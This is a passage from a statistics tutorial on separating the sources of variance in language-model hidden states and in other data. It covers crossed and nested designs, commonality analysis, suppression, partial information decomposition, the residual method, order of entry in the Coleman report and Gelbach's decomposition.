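| Class | 5 to 10% | 4 to 8% |
| Interaction | 10 to 25% | 5 to 9% |

So the representation of "walk" as a verb contains more than the separate effects of "walk" and "verb" added together. This interaction was below 1 percent in the input layer and grew with depth. It is also the part most affected by noise, because noise in the 156 averages adds equally to the estimated effects of the words and the interaction, while the real effect of the words is several times larger. The split-half method described earlier therefore matters most for the interaction.

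Effects with separate sums of squares can still share a direction in the space of hidden states, so their directions have to be measured separately. The running example has only one dimension, so harm and hostility act along the same line, yet their sums of squares still separate when the prompts are balanced. Houghton and colleagues found that the effects of word and class were nearly perpendicular, with less than 1 percent of the word effect lying along the class direction. But 7 to 24 percent of the interaction lay within the space spanned by the word and class effects, several times more than expected by chance. Removing the class direction from a hidden state would therefore leave most of the word effect intact, but it would also leave some class information. A simple classifier could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses with at least 90 percent accuracy.

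The equal weighting balances word and class, but not other factors such as the preceding words. Nouns follow different words than verbs do, so some of the interaction could come from that context. In a test of this, predictions from the hidden state just before the word accounted for 8 to 21 percent of the interaction.

### Persona and task

Prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, recommend a book" combine a persona with a task. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tested whether the effects of the two add up. Xu crossed four personas with three tasks in one grid, and eight detailed personas with six tasks in a larger one. For every combination, Xu compared four prompts: one with both the persona and the task, one with the persona and a baseline task, one with the task and a baseline persona ("a thoughtful person"), and one with both baselines.

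Xu measures each effect as a change from the baseline prompt rather than from an average, so this design doesn't produce variance shares. The persona effect is the change a persona makes on the baseline task, so it includes any interaction between the persona and that task. In a two-by-two table with levels coded −1 and +1, main effects A for persona and B for task, and interaction I, the measured persona effect is 2(A − I), the measured task effect is 2(B − I), and the departure from additivity is 4I. An analyst could compute variance shares from the same grid by averaging over its rows and columns.

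The effects added up fairly well near the start of the answer. At layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small model from Google, the median cosine between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects was 0.82 at the last token of the prompt and 0.88 at the first generated token. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its square is the share of the joint effect's squared length that a rescaled sum can account for, which is about two thirds at the last prompt token and three quarters at the first generated token. The persona and task effects had a cosine of only about 0.2 with each other, so the agreement isn't due to all the effects pointing the same way.

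Xu then replaced the hidden state at the last prompt token with the additive prediction and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's original and new predictions for ten tokens, which is zero when they are identical. On the smaller grid, the median divergence rose from 0.0004 at layer 6 to 0.033 at layer 10, 0.371 at layer 14 and 1.371 at layer 18. Additivity therefore appears to hold very well in early layers but poorly in later ones.

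The results at early layers probably make the additive prediction look better than it is, though. Later layers can still read the persona from the preceding tokens after the replacement, so even a bad prediction might do little damage. Xu's data are consistent with this. Words typical of the persona appeared in 16 of 24 answers without any intervention, in 14 with the additive prediction at layer 14, and in 15 when Xu subtracted the persona effect altogether. They appeared in one when the persona text was deleted from the prompt.

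### Nested designs

Some sources cannot be crossed because one sits inside the other. Each token belongs to one category, for example, so nobody can hold the token fixed and vary its category. In such a nested design, the law of total variance gives the split:

variance of h = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

In the law of total variance, the within-group and between-group terms both weight each group by its size. The law holds because each value's difference from the overall mean is its difference from its group mean plus the group mean's difference from the overall mean. The first part averages to zero within every group and the second is constant there, so their product averages to zero and the two variances add. Unlike the argument for crossed designs, this works for groups of any size, so the prompts can be natural text. Applying the law again to the group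 means adds another level.

Nesting settles how to divide the explained variance because each token determines its category, so adding the category to a regression that already includes the tokens explains nothing more. Researchers usually credit the category with all the variance that category means can explain, and the token with the differences within each category. They could instead credit the tokens with all the explained variance, but few people would find that informative.

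Abrahao's split, mentioned earlier, has three levels: context, the identity of the next token, and the category of that token. The hidden states came from the second-to-last layer, with Wikipedia articles as input. The main analysis covered about 500 to 560 tokens per model, each occurring at least 50 times as the next token. Context accounted for 79 to 91 percent of the variance in 13 of the 14 models and 69 percent in GPT-2 XL, which was an outlier throughout. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, is typical, with 82.5 percent for context, 8.8 percent for token identity and 8.7 percent for category. Extending the analysis to about 25,000 tokens in several of the models barely changed the results.

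Abrahao formed the categories by running a clustering algorithm on the hidden states themselves, which favours the category share. The choice of categories doesn't affect the context share, however, because merging or splitting them only moves variance between category and identity. With at least 50 occurrences per token, noise in the token means can shift less than two percentage points of variance from context to the other levels.

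"Context" here, however, covers everything that varies while the next token stays the same, including the word the model has just processed. Houghton and colleagues grouped hidden states by that current word and found that it accounted for 19 to 38 percent of the variance in individual hidden states, while context accounted for 56 to 72 percent. The two studies used different models, layers and scalings, so one can't subtract their figures, but some of Abrahao's context share presumably comes from the identity of the current word.

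### Sources that nobody can set by hand

Writing prompts doesn't help separate the sources if one of them is something the model produces, such as whether its answer is correct. The analyst can instead select cases where the sources differ. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied correctness together with self-judgement, which is whether the model says yes when asked if its answer was right. The two usually agree, so a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones may track self-judgement instead of correctness.

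Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept questions with both right and wrong answers, and chose one of each. Lu kept a pair only if the model's judgements of both answers were confident. This gave four groups, including right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Lu fitted a direction only to correctness on either mathematics or film questions and tested it on the other subject. The direction ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in 57 to 87 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and subject.

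Averaging over the four groups with equal weights, as in a crossed design, gives one direction for each source. In all eight tests, the self-judgement direction carried over to the other subject, while the correctness direction did worse than chance. In these four models, at least, much of what looked like a general signal of correctness was self-judgement. Lu adds that we can't tell from the selected cases how often the two sources conflict in ordinary use.

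### What a balanced set leaves out

The shares of 25 and 5 percent apply to the balanced prompts and would change if the analyst chose a wider or narrower range of harmfulness. Balancing also gives interactions more weight. In the two-by-two example, the interaction contributes 0.10 to the variance of h in the crossed design but only 0.064 in the ordinary prompts, where the unusual combinations are rarer.

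Designed and natural data can differ greatly. The persona components in *The Assistant Axis*, for example, left most of the variance in ordinary chat responses unexplained. An analyst can't learn what drives variation in real use from a balanced set alone.

Some combinations are also unnatural, such as an abusive request for a pancake recipe, and the network may respond to the oddness. This problem hardly arises in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, where Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) crossed 31 programming tasks with ten programming languages, because adding up the digits of a number is a reasonable request in any of them. A related problem is that the network may respond to the editing itself. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared hidden states for edited and unedited prompts along six dimensions,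 such as risk and effort, and attributed most of the average differences to a shared signal that somebody had modified the prompt. One component accounted for 68 to 97 percent of the variation among the six differences, depending on the model. The obvious precaution is to edit the prompts at every level of a factor, so that the shared signal ends up in the overall mean. Xu's baseline prompts do this by including a persona too, the "thoughtful person".

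The calculation for the running example assumed that the coefficients stay the same, but they may not. In ordinary prompts, hostility might come with slang, short sentences and spelling mistakes, and its coefficient of 0.219 would include any effect these have on h. If the analyst's hostile prompts are fluent and well spelled, the coefficient will change. It can also change if the relationship between harm and h is not linear, because the best-fitting straight line then depends on which levels of harm the prompts cover.

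The analyst can test whether the coefficients carry over by using the regression from the balanced prompts to predict h in ordinary ones. If they do, the predictions should reach an R² of about 0.39, as a regression fitted to ordinary prompts would. The coefficients then give a well-founded account of how h responds to each source. But harm and hostility are still correlated in the ordinary prompts, so the mixed term of 0.123 reappears.

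## Separating unique from shared variance

Analysts who study ordinary prompts can't balance the sources, but they can report the overlap as a separate quantity instead of dividing it. The explained variance of h then has one part unique to harmfulness, one unique to hostility, and one that the regression can't assign to either.

Psychologists and education researchers call this commonality analysis, and ecologists call it variation partitioning. *Partialling out the Spatial Component of Ecological Variation* (Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau, 1992) introduced the ecological version to separate the influence of environment from that of location on communities of mites, forest plants and bacteria. The algebra is the same, but ecologists usually work with blocks of variables and tables of species, while psychologists more often work with single variables and one outcome.

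### Two sources

For two sources, Legendre uses three regressions: one on each source alone and one on both. In the running example, the R² values are 0.360 for harmfulness, 0.250 for hostility and 0.391 for both. The rest is subtraction:

unique to harmfulness = 0.391 − 0.250 = 0.141

unique to hostility = 0.391 − 0.360 = 0.031

shared = 0.360 + 0.250 − 0.391 = 0.219

Adding the two separate R² values counts the overlap twice, so subtracting the joint R² from their sum gives the overlap. The two unique parts and the shared part add up to 0.391, and the shared part is 56 percent of that. The same steps work for blocks of variables and whole hidden states.

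The shared part is larger than the mixed term of 0.123 because it also includes some of the squared terms. When harmfulness leaves the regression, hostility stands in for 36 percent of β1², and the reverse happens when hostility leaves. So

shared = 2β1β2ρ + ρ²(β1² + β2²) = 0.123 + 0.096 = 0.219

Shared parts of this size are common in ecology. *Variation partitioning*, a teaching text from the Quebec Centre for Biodiversity Science (QCBS), analyses data on fish communities at 29 sites. Water chemistry alone explains 24.1 percent of the variation in species (adjusted R²), topography alone explains 11.2 percent, and 23.3 percent is shared.

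The names analysts give the parts can introduce assumptions. Borcard, Legendre and Drapeau called the shared part the "spatial component of environmental influence", which attributes it to the environment. That is often reasonable, since mites respond to the moisture of the peat and not to its map coordinates. But the justification comes from knowledge of mites, not from the regression. An analyst who called the 0.219 "harmfulness expressed through hostility" would make a similar assumption with less to support it.

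Unique variance is unique only among the sources in the regression. Legendre warns that variation unique to location may come from environmental variables that nobody measured. Likewise, adding slang as a source could reduce hostility's unique variance from 0.031 to zero.

### Three or more sources

Three sources give seven parts: three unique parts, three that exactly two sources share, and one that all three share. They require seven regressions. Writing R²(13) for the regression on sources 1 and 3, and so on, the formulas are

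unique to 1 = R²(123) − R²(23)

shared by 1 and 2 only = R²(13) + R²(23) − R²(3) − R²(123)

shared by all three = R²(1) + R²(2) + R²(3) − R²(12) − R²(13) − R²(23) + R²(123)

Adding source 1 to a regression that already contains source 3 raises the explained variance by R²(13) − R²(3). If the regression also contains source 2, adding source 1 raises it by R²(123) − R²(23). Subtracting the second difference from the first gives the variance that source 1 shares with source 2 but not with source 3.

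In general, k sources give 2^k − 1 parts, and inclusion–exclusion gives the formula for each. To find the part shared by a particular group of sources, or unique to a source if the group has only one, the analyst takes every subset of the group, including the empty one, and computes R² for that subset together with all the sources outside the group. The part is the sum of these R² values, with a plus sign for subsets that have an odd number of members and a minus sign for the rest.

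These formulas are easy to get wrong by hand. In an erratum to a 2008 article on software for commonality analysis, Nimon, Lewis and colleagues corrected all three of their formulas for pairs of sources. Their 2010 *Erratum* changed a sign in one of the formulas for four sources. A useful check is that all the parts must add up to the full R², and the parts involving any one source to its R² when used alone.

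Ten sources would give 1,023 parts, of which only ten are unique. Few readers could make sense of the other 1,013, so it is usually better to combine related sources into blocks. The partitioning function in vegan accepts at most four blocks.

### Interactions and significance tests

Legendre describes the shared part as an intersection, "not the interaction". None of the three regressions contains an interaction term, so they can't measure an interaction. The shared part in the running example is 0.219 even if the effects of harmfulness and hostility simply add up. A crossed design can have a large interaction and no shared part. To measure the interaction, an analyst can enter the product of the two scores as another source.

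No single regression estimates the shared part, so it has no ordinary significance test. Harmfulness and hostility each use one degree of freedom and the joint regression uses two, which leaves none for the shared part. Legendre's instructions for mapping the fitted values at each site therefore cover the unique parts and the three full regressions, but not the shared part.

The analyst can still calculate a confidence interval for the shared part. With 500 independent prompts and normally distributed data, large-sample theory gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.27, which is wide but excludes zero.

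### Negative shared variance

The shared part depends on each source's correlation with the target as well as on the correlation between the sources. Suppose the correlation between h and hostility is 0.2 instead of 0.5, while harmfulness still correlates at 0.6 with both h and hostility. The joint R² is then 0.400, which is the sum of the separate values, 0.36 and 0.04, so the shared part is zero even though the two sources are still correlated at 0.6.

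If the correlation between h and hostility falls to zero, the shared part becomes negative. The coefficients are 0.9375 for harmfulness and −0.5625 for hostility, and the three regressions give

R² of harmfulness = 0.36

R² of hostility = 0

R² of both = 0.5625

shared = 0.36 + 0 − 0.5625 = −0.2025

The unique parts are 0.5625 for harmfulness and 0.2025 for hostility, and their sum exceeds the total R². Hostility alone explains none of the variance in h, yet adding it to harmfulness raises R² from 0.36 to 0.5625.

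This is called suppression. Suppose that h depends only on true harmfulness, with a correlation of 0.75, and that true harmfulness is independent of hostility. The raters find rude requests more alarming, so their harm rating equals 0.8 times true harmfulness plus 0.6 times hostility. This produces the correlations above. Given both scores, the regression can subtract the hostility from the rating and recover true harmfulness, so R² rises to 0.75², or 0.5625. Hostility improves the prediction because it explains the errors in the rating, even though it has no effect on h. Its "unique" 20 percent is therefore not evidence that the network represents hostility along this direction.

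The shared part is negative when the joint R² exceeds the sum of the separate R² values, or equivalently when adding either source to the other raises R² by more than that source explains alone. QCBS says that a negative shared part means the sources explain the target better together than either does by itself. This is too loose, because it is also true of the original example, where the shared part is positive.

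Small negative values can also come from sampling error, so an analyst should check the bootstrap interval before inferring suppression. Legendre interprets negative values as zero. Doing so here would make the parts add up to 0.765 when the total is 0.5625, and would hide the suppression.

### Redundancy and synergy

The two examples suggest that the shared part combines redundancy and synergy. Sources are redundant when each provides the same information about the target, and synergistic when together they provide information that neither provides alone. The shared part is redundancy minus synergy, so it is negative when synergy is larger. A value near zero can mean that there is little of either or a lot of both.

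Information theory has the same problem. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Co-information is the sum of the information that each of two sources provides about a target, minus the information they provide jointly. According to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016), researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative one as a sign of synergy, as if the two could not occur together. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) gives an example in which two sources provide half a bit of redundant information and half a bit of synergistic information, so the co-information is zero.

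Williams and Beer proposed a method, partial information decomposition, that reports redundancy and synergy separately. It divides the information from two sources into four parts that are never negative:

1. For each possible value of the target, find how much information each source gives about that value, and take the smaller amount. The average of these amounts over all values of the target is the redundancy.
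2. Subtract the redundancy from each source's own information. The remainder is unique to that source.
3. Subtract the redundancy and both unique parts from the joint information. What is left is the synergy.

For normally distributed data, an R² corresponds to ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits. In both examples harmfulness is the more informative source at every value of h, so the redundancy equals all the information that hostility provides by itself. The decomposition, in bits, is

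| | Running example | Suppression example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.208 | 0 |
| Unique to harmfulness | 0.114 | 0.322 |
| Unique to hostility | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0.035 | 0.274 |
| Total | 0.357 | 0.596 |

In the suppression example, hostility has no unique information, which is a better description than the 0.2025 of unique variance from commonality analysis. Commonality analysis counts everything a source adds to a regression as unique variance, including its synergy with the other sources.

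The answer depends on how redundancy is defined, and the definition Williams and Beer chose compares amounts of information without checking whether the information is the same. If harmfulness and hostility were uncorrelated, and their correlations with h stayed at 0.6 and 0.5, the redundancy would still be 0.208 bits. Many people would say that independent sources should have no redundancy, or at least much less. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure doesn't fully capture the concept, and proposes a geometric one instead. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) notes that a decomposition without negative parts has proved surprisingly hard to achieve even for three sources. It also proves that a family of redundancy measures, based on what the sources have in common, can't produce such a decomposition in some cases where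 the sources are independent.

With three sources, even the sign of the part they all share is ambiguous. Williams and Beer show this for information with two extreme cases. In the first, three sources are copies of the target. In the second, the target depends on whether an odd number of three binary sources equal 1, so any two are useless without the third. The three-way term is +1 bit in both cases, although the first is pure redundancy and the second is pure synergy.

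Linear regression can't reproduce the second case, because sources that are all uncorrelated with the target explain nothing together, but it has a similar problem. Suppose a harm rating is the sum of true harmfulness, hostility and prompt length, which are independent and have equal variances, and h is exactly true harmfulness. The rating explains a third of the variance in h by itself, half with either of the other sources, and all of it with both. By the formula above, the part shared by all three sources is 1/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1, or a third. Yet hostility and length are unrelated to h, so there is no variance in h that each of the three sources could explain by itself.

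Partial information decomposition would distinguish these cases, but it has 18 parts for three sources and more than 5 × 10²² for eight, compared with 7 and 255 for commonality analysis. For most work on hidden states, it seems more practical to report the shared part with its sign and compare what each source explains alone with what it adds to the others.

### Language model features and brain responses

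Neuroscientists use variance partitioning to find out why the hidden states of language models predict brain activity. The hidden states are sources, and the target is the response at each voxel, a small region of the brain. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) compared hidden states from the middle of LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, with scores for 65 interpretable properties of words in context, such as whether they relate to motion, faces or fear. They used brain scans of seven people listening to stories, fitted the regressions on nine stories and tested them on another.

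Averaged over the whole brain, LLaMA's hidden states explained 3.9 percent of the variance in brain responses, the interpretable scores explained 2.8 percent, and both together explained 3.9 percent. The shared part was 2.8 percent, with 1.1 percent unique to LLaMA and 0.07 percent unique to the scores. That shared part is 71 percent of what LLaMA explains and 98 percent of what the scores explain, but only 2.8 percent of the total variance. Because the percentage depends on the denominator, a report of "shared variance" should always include it.

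The result suggests that most of the information in LLaMA that helps predict these brain responses overlaps with fairly simple aspects of meaning. There are some reasons for caution:

- LLaMA had 256 to 512 words of context, while the interpretable scores used a window of 10 tokens. Kolling and Toneva acknowledge that LLaMA's unique part may partly reflect the longer context.
- Language models produced the interpretable scores, and two of the four models came from the same family as LLaMA2-7B. The scores do agree fairly well with human judgments.
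- The scores partly track how many content words the listener hears during each scan. If LLaMA's features do too, some of the shared part could reflect the pace of speech.
- The joint regression seems to use one ridge penalty for both blocks, which tends to favour the larger one. This could make the unique part of the interpretable scores too small and the shared part too large.

Kolling and Toneva tested the shared variance for significance. They shuffled blocks of time to break the link between predicted and actual responses, and repeated the partitioning 1,000 times. The observed shared variance was well above the shuffled values. This rules out that the predictions are unrelated to the brain responses, but it does not directly test overlap, because shuffling destroys the unique variance too.

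Their experiments with individual properties show that a useful source can have little unique variance when many others are correlated with it. Removing any one of the 65 properties reduced the variance shared with LLaMA by at most about 3 percent. The individual reductions for the 20 properties with the largest effects add up to 17 percent, but removing all 20 at once reduced the shared variance by 27 percent. Removing only the score for landmarks, for example, leaves the score for scenes, which can replace much of it because the two have a correlation of 0.82.

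Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, did a similar analysis with brain scans of three people looking at pictures of objects. They compared vectors from LLaMA3-70B with 66-dimensional vectors derived from millions of human judgments of similarity. To avoid giving the language model an advantage, they first reduced its vectors to 66 dimensions. The two sets of vectors explained much of the same variance, especially in higher visual areas. The human-derived vectors explained more unique variance in early visual areas, which respond to features like edges and colour. This fits the paper's separate finding that the language model's vectors were worst at capturing colour, texture and shape.

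### Scene and target in a robot policy

Partitioning can also show how training changes a network. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Robot training data often pairs a given scene with the same task each time, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues instructed four policies in a simulator to pick up a different visible object, the robots still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials.

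To see what had happened inside two of the policies, they built 60 prompts from ten simulated scenes, each with six possible target objects. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each instruction and reduced them to 12 components, using the same components before and after fine-tuning on robot tasks. They then regressed each component on the scene, on the target object, and on both. In every layer they analysed from the second onward, the variance unique to the scene rose in all 12 components and the variance unique to the target fell.

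These are ordinary R² values, which are too high with so few prompts. Ten scene labels would explain about 15 percent of the variance in pure noise across 60 prompts. But this bias is present before and after fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to account for such a consistent shift.

A network can still encode the target when the target's unique variance is low. Linear probes could identify the target object almost perfectly even after fine-tuning. A probe needs only a direction that separates the targets, and this direction can carry very little of the total variance. Jiang and colleagues say that the shares describe how the representation is organised, but don't establish why the robots ignore their instructions.

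### Removing one source first

Another way to find the unique part is to remove one source from the other before predicting the target. The analyst regresses harmfulness on hostility and uses the residual to predict h. Neuroscientists call this the residual method. In the running example, the residual is x1 − 0.6x2, which has a variance of 0.64 and a covariance with h of 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It explains 0.3²/0.64 = 0.141 of the variance of h, exactly the unique part from commonality analysis.

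The two methods agree exactly here because ordinary regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with hostility. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficient, so its residual still correlates with hostility. If the penalty halves the coefficient, the residual becomes x1 − 0.3x2 and explains 0.277 of the variance, nearly twice the correct figure.

Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*. In simulations with known answers, partitioning slightly overestimated the unique variance, while the residual method tended to underestimate it, with larger errors when it used ridge regression. Overfitting may explain the underestimates. A regression with many predictors can match part of a source by chance, so removing the overlap also removes some of the source's unique information.

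They also used real brain scans of people reading stories. Features that describe the meaning of words seem to predict activity in the visual cortex, presumably because words with different meanings also look different on the screen. Controlling for a block of 26 features describing the letters on the screen largely removed this effect with every method. When they controlled instead for 4,028 features describing visual motion, partitioning left the least unique variance for meaning, and the residual method with ridge regression left the most. This favours partitioning if they are right that meaning should explain almost nothing in the visual cortex. They compared only two blocks at a time, and most studies use more.

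One advantage of the residual method is that it produces a value for every prompt, whereas partitioning gives only totals. An analyst can look up which prompts are much more harmful than their hostility predicts, or use the residuals in a different kind of model. Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with one source removed from the other and got similar results. This is a sensible check, since the two methods are easy to run side by side.

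Analysts also need to say whether they removed hostility from harmfulness, from h, or from both. Hostility explains 25 percent of the variance in h, so removing it from h leaves a variance of 0.75, which is the denominator for any fraction computed from the residual.

| Hostility removed from | Variance explained by harmfulness | Denominator | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness only | 0.141 | 1 | 0.141 |
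| Harmfulness and h | 0.141 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| h only | 0.090 | 0.75 | 0.120 |

The 0.188 is called the partial R². In Legendre's terms, it is the unique part divided by the sum of the unique part and the unexplained variance. It measures how much of the variance that hostility leaves unexplained can be explained by harmfulness, but it can look impressive when hostility leaves little unexplained. If hostility explained 95 percent of the variance in h and harmfulness a further 2 percent, the partial R² of harmfulness would be 0.40. The partial R² of hostility is 0.031/0.64, or 0.048. Adding this to 0.188 gives a number with no useful meaning, because partial R² values for different sources have different denominators.

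Removing hostility from h alone is usually a mistake. The harm scores still contain variation associated with hostility, which h no longer contains, so that variation acts as noise and weakens the relationship. The result, 0.090 of the original variance, is too low by more than a third.

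## Entering sources one at a time, and what the order decides

Commonality analysis does not assign the 0.219 that harmfulness and hostility share to either source. A sequential analysis assigns it by adding the sources to the regression one at a time and crediting each with the rise in R² when it enters. These shares always add up to the full R², because each rise starts where the previous one ended.

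| | Enters first | Enters second |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.360 | 0.141 |
| Hostility | 0.250 | 0.031 |

The two figures in each row differ by 0.219, which is the whole shared part. The R² of harmfulness alone consists of its unique part and the shared part, so hostility can add only its own unique part afterwards. In terms of the coefficients, Grömping shows that the first source gets

β1² + 2β1β2ρ + β2²ρ² = 0.220 + 0.123 + 0.017 = 0.360

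This is its own squared term, the entire mixed term, and 36 percent of the other source's squared term.

With more sources, each one gets its unique part plus everything it shares only with sources that enter later. If the order is 1, 2, 3, source 2 gets its unique part and whatever it shares with source 3 alone. A source can get more by entering later when the shared part is negative. In the suppression example, harmfulness gets 0.36 if it enters first and 0.5625 if it enters second.

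The order can be accidental. For example, the standard analysis-of-variance table in the statistics program R lists sequential sums of squares in the order the analyst typed the sources.

### The Coleman report

The best-known dispute about order concerns American schools. In 1966 the sociologist James Coleman and colleagues published *Equality of Educational Opportunity*, a large government study, and many readers concluded that families mattered and schools didn't. In a retrospective with the same title, Gamoran and Long (2006) report that five sets of school factors accounted for 8 percent of the variance in ninth-grade verbal test scores. Student body characteristics made up 5 of those 8 points and teacher qualities 1. Adding two family background factors and one attitude to the model raised the total to 38 percent.

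Coleman's team generally controlled for family background before measuring what school resources added. Children from richer families tend to go to better-equipped schools, so this order credits family background with all the variance the two sources share.

The economists Bowles and Levin (1968), in *The Determinants of Scholastic Achievement*, objected that such techniques were inappropriate when the explanatory variables depend on each other. They also thought the study had measured school resources poorly, which would shift still more variance to the family, just as the noisy harm ratings shifted it to hostility. Alexander Mood, one of Coleman's co-authors, responded by reporting the shared variance separately, and this became commonality analysis.

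Cain and Watts, in *Problems in Making Policy Inferences from the Coleman Report*, rejected variance shares as a guide to policy. They analysed the variance that a variable uniquely explains, which is its share when it enters last. They point out that ranking variables by this share amounts to comparing their effects in very odd units, the standard deviation of the part of each variable that the others can't predict. A one-unit change in teacher quality and a one-unit change in school facilities needn't cost the same or be equally feasible in these units. A policymaker would rather know how much scores would rise for a given amount of money, which requires a causal model and its regression coefficients.

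They suspected that the authors had confused statistical significance with importance, since the usual F statistic for a variable is proportional to its unique variance. In the running example with 500 prompts, hostility's unique variance of 0.031 gives an F of about 25. That is overwhelming evidence that its coefficient isn't zero, but hostility still uniquely explains only about 3 percent of the variance. The algebra was also easy to get wrong. According to Cain and Watts, Coleman's reply to Bowles and Levin defined the unique contribution in a way that is correct only for variables with a variance of 1.

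The objection to the method was sound, but other analyses mostly supported the finding. Gamoran and Long report that Hanushek and Kain tried other causal orders in 1972 and still found that school resources had a limited effect. In the same year, Smith reached a similar conclusion using regression coefficients instead of explained variance.

Resources varied little among American schools, so they could explain little of the variation in scores, even if they mattered a lot. A small share therefore doesn't mean that spending on schools is useless. In a later randomised experiment in Tennessee, smaller classes raised test scores in the early grades.

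### Gelbach's decomposition

Economists interested in one variable often add others one at a time to see how its coefficient changes. In a working paper, Gelbach (2009) distinguishes two reasons for doing this. Some researchers want to show that the coefficient is robust, while others want to account for it, for example by measuring how much of the wage gap between black and white Americans goes away when they control for schooling. The second use is especially risky because the answer depends on which covariates are already in the regression.

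*How much do Covariates Matter?*, a tutorial for the Python regression package PyFixest, illustrates this with 4,165 observations of American workers. Men earn 0.474 log points more than women without controls and 0.410 more with six covariates. The first two columns below show how much of the gap disappears when each covariate enters, with the other five always in the same order. The last column uses the decomposition from the published version of Gelbach's *When Do Covariates Matter?* (2016). Its entries don't quite add up because of rounding.

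| Reduction in the wage gap | Ethnicity enters last | Ethnicity enters first | Gelbach's decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.023 |
| Education | 0.000 | −0.014 | 0.001 |
| Experience | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Occupation | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Industry | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Year | −0.004 | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Total | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Gelbach starts from the formula for omitted-variable bias. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out this formula with three kinds of regression. The "short" regression leaves out the covariates, the "long" one includes them, and auxiliary regressions predict each covariate from the variable of interest. The variable of interest's short coefficient equals its long coefficient plus a sum over the covariates, in which each covariate's long coefficient is multiplied by the coefficient from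 its auxiliary regression. In the running example, leaving out hostility raises the coefficient of harmfulness from 0.469 to 0.600.

Each product in the formula is one covariate's contribution. For the wage gap, the steps are:

1. Regress log wages on gender alone, which gives 0.474.
2. Regress log wages on gender and all six covariates, which gives 0.410 and a coefficient for each covariate.
3. Regress each covariate on gender alone, to find how much men and women differ in it. (PyFixest describes this step backwards, as a regression of gender on the covariate, but its formula is right.)
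4. Multiply each difference from step 3 by the covariate's coefficient from step 2.

None of these regressions depends on an order of entry. Ethnicity, a binary variable here, has a coefficient of 0.133 in the full regression. When it enters first, its coefficient is 0.227 because it picks up some of the effects of covariates that are still missing, so the gap falls by more. The year of observation doesn't differ between men and women in these data, so Gelbach's method attributes none of the gap to it. In the sequential analysis, adding it still changes the gap because it is related to experience and changes the coefficients.

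Gelbach's decomposition divides the change in a coefficient, not R², so it can't replace variance shares. It suits an analyst who mainly cares about harmfulness and wants to know why its coefficient falls when hostility, slang and prompt length are added to the regression. The results still depend on which covariates the analyst includes.

Conventions other than the order of entry can also affect the result. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, a special case of Gelbach's method, divides the difference between two groups' average outcomes into a part that their characteristics explain and an unexplained part. The analyst must choose which group's coefficients to use, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that this choice can reverse the conclusion.

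The decomposition also doesn't show what a contribution means causally. Hostility accounts for 0.131 of the 0.600. That 0.131 is an indirect effect of harmfulness if harmful intentions make people hostile, but it is confounding if hostility makes requests more harmful.

### One set of correlations, three causal graphs

An order of entry is easiest to justify when it follows the causal order. The correlations in the running example fit several causal graphs. For each graph, we assume that harmfulness and hostility affect h with coefficients of 0.469 and 0.219, and that everything else affecting h is independent of them.

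Suppose that harmful intentions make people write with more hostility. Hostility is then 0.6 times harmfulness plus an independent remainder u2, which has a variance of 0.64. Substituting this into the regression gives

h = 0.469x1 + 0.219(0.6x1 + u2) + error = 0.600x1 + 0.219u2 + error

Harmfulness is uncorrelated with hostility's remainder, u2, so there is no mixed term to divide. Harmfulness contributes 0.600² = 0.360, and u2 contributes 0.219² × 0.64 = 0.031. These are the sequential shares when harmfulness is entered first.

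Now suppose the influence runs the other way, perhaps because people who start out hostile go on to ask for worse things. The same substitution gives 0.500² = 0.250 for hostility and leaves 0.469² × 0.64 = 0.141 for harmfulness.

A third possibility is that neither source influences the other and both depend on a common cause Z, such as how angry the writer is. If Z acts equally on both, its correlation with each must be √0.6, or 0.775, to produce their correlation of 0.6. Each source then has an independent remainder with variance 0.4. If Z affects h only through the two sources, its total effect on h is 0.775 × (0.469 + 0.219) = 0.533, which contributes 0.533² = 0.284 to the variance of h. The remainders contribute 0.469² × 0.4 = 0.088 and 0.219² × 0.4 = 0.019.

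| | Harmfulness causes hostility | Hostility causes harmfulness | Z causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | – | – | 0.284 |
| Harmfulness | 0.360 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
| Hostility | 0.031 | 0.250 | 0.019 |
| Total | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.391 |

Each of these numbers is the amount by which the variance of h would fall if that source's independent variation disappeared. For example, suppose harmfulness causes hostility. If every prompt were equally harmful, hostility would also vary less, and the variance of h would fall by 0.360.

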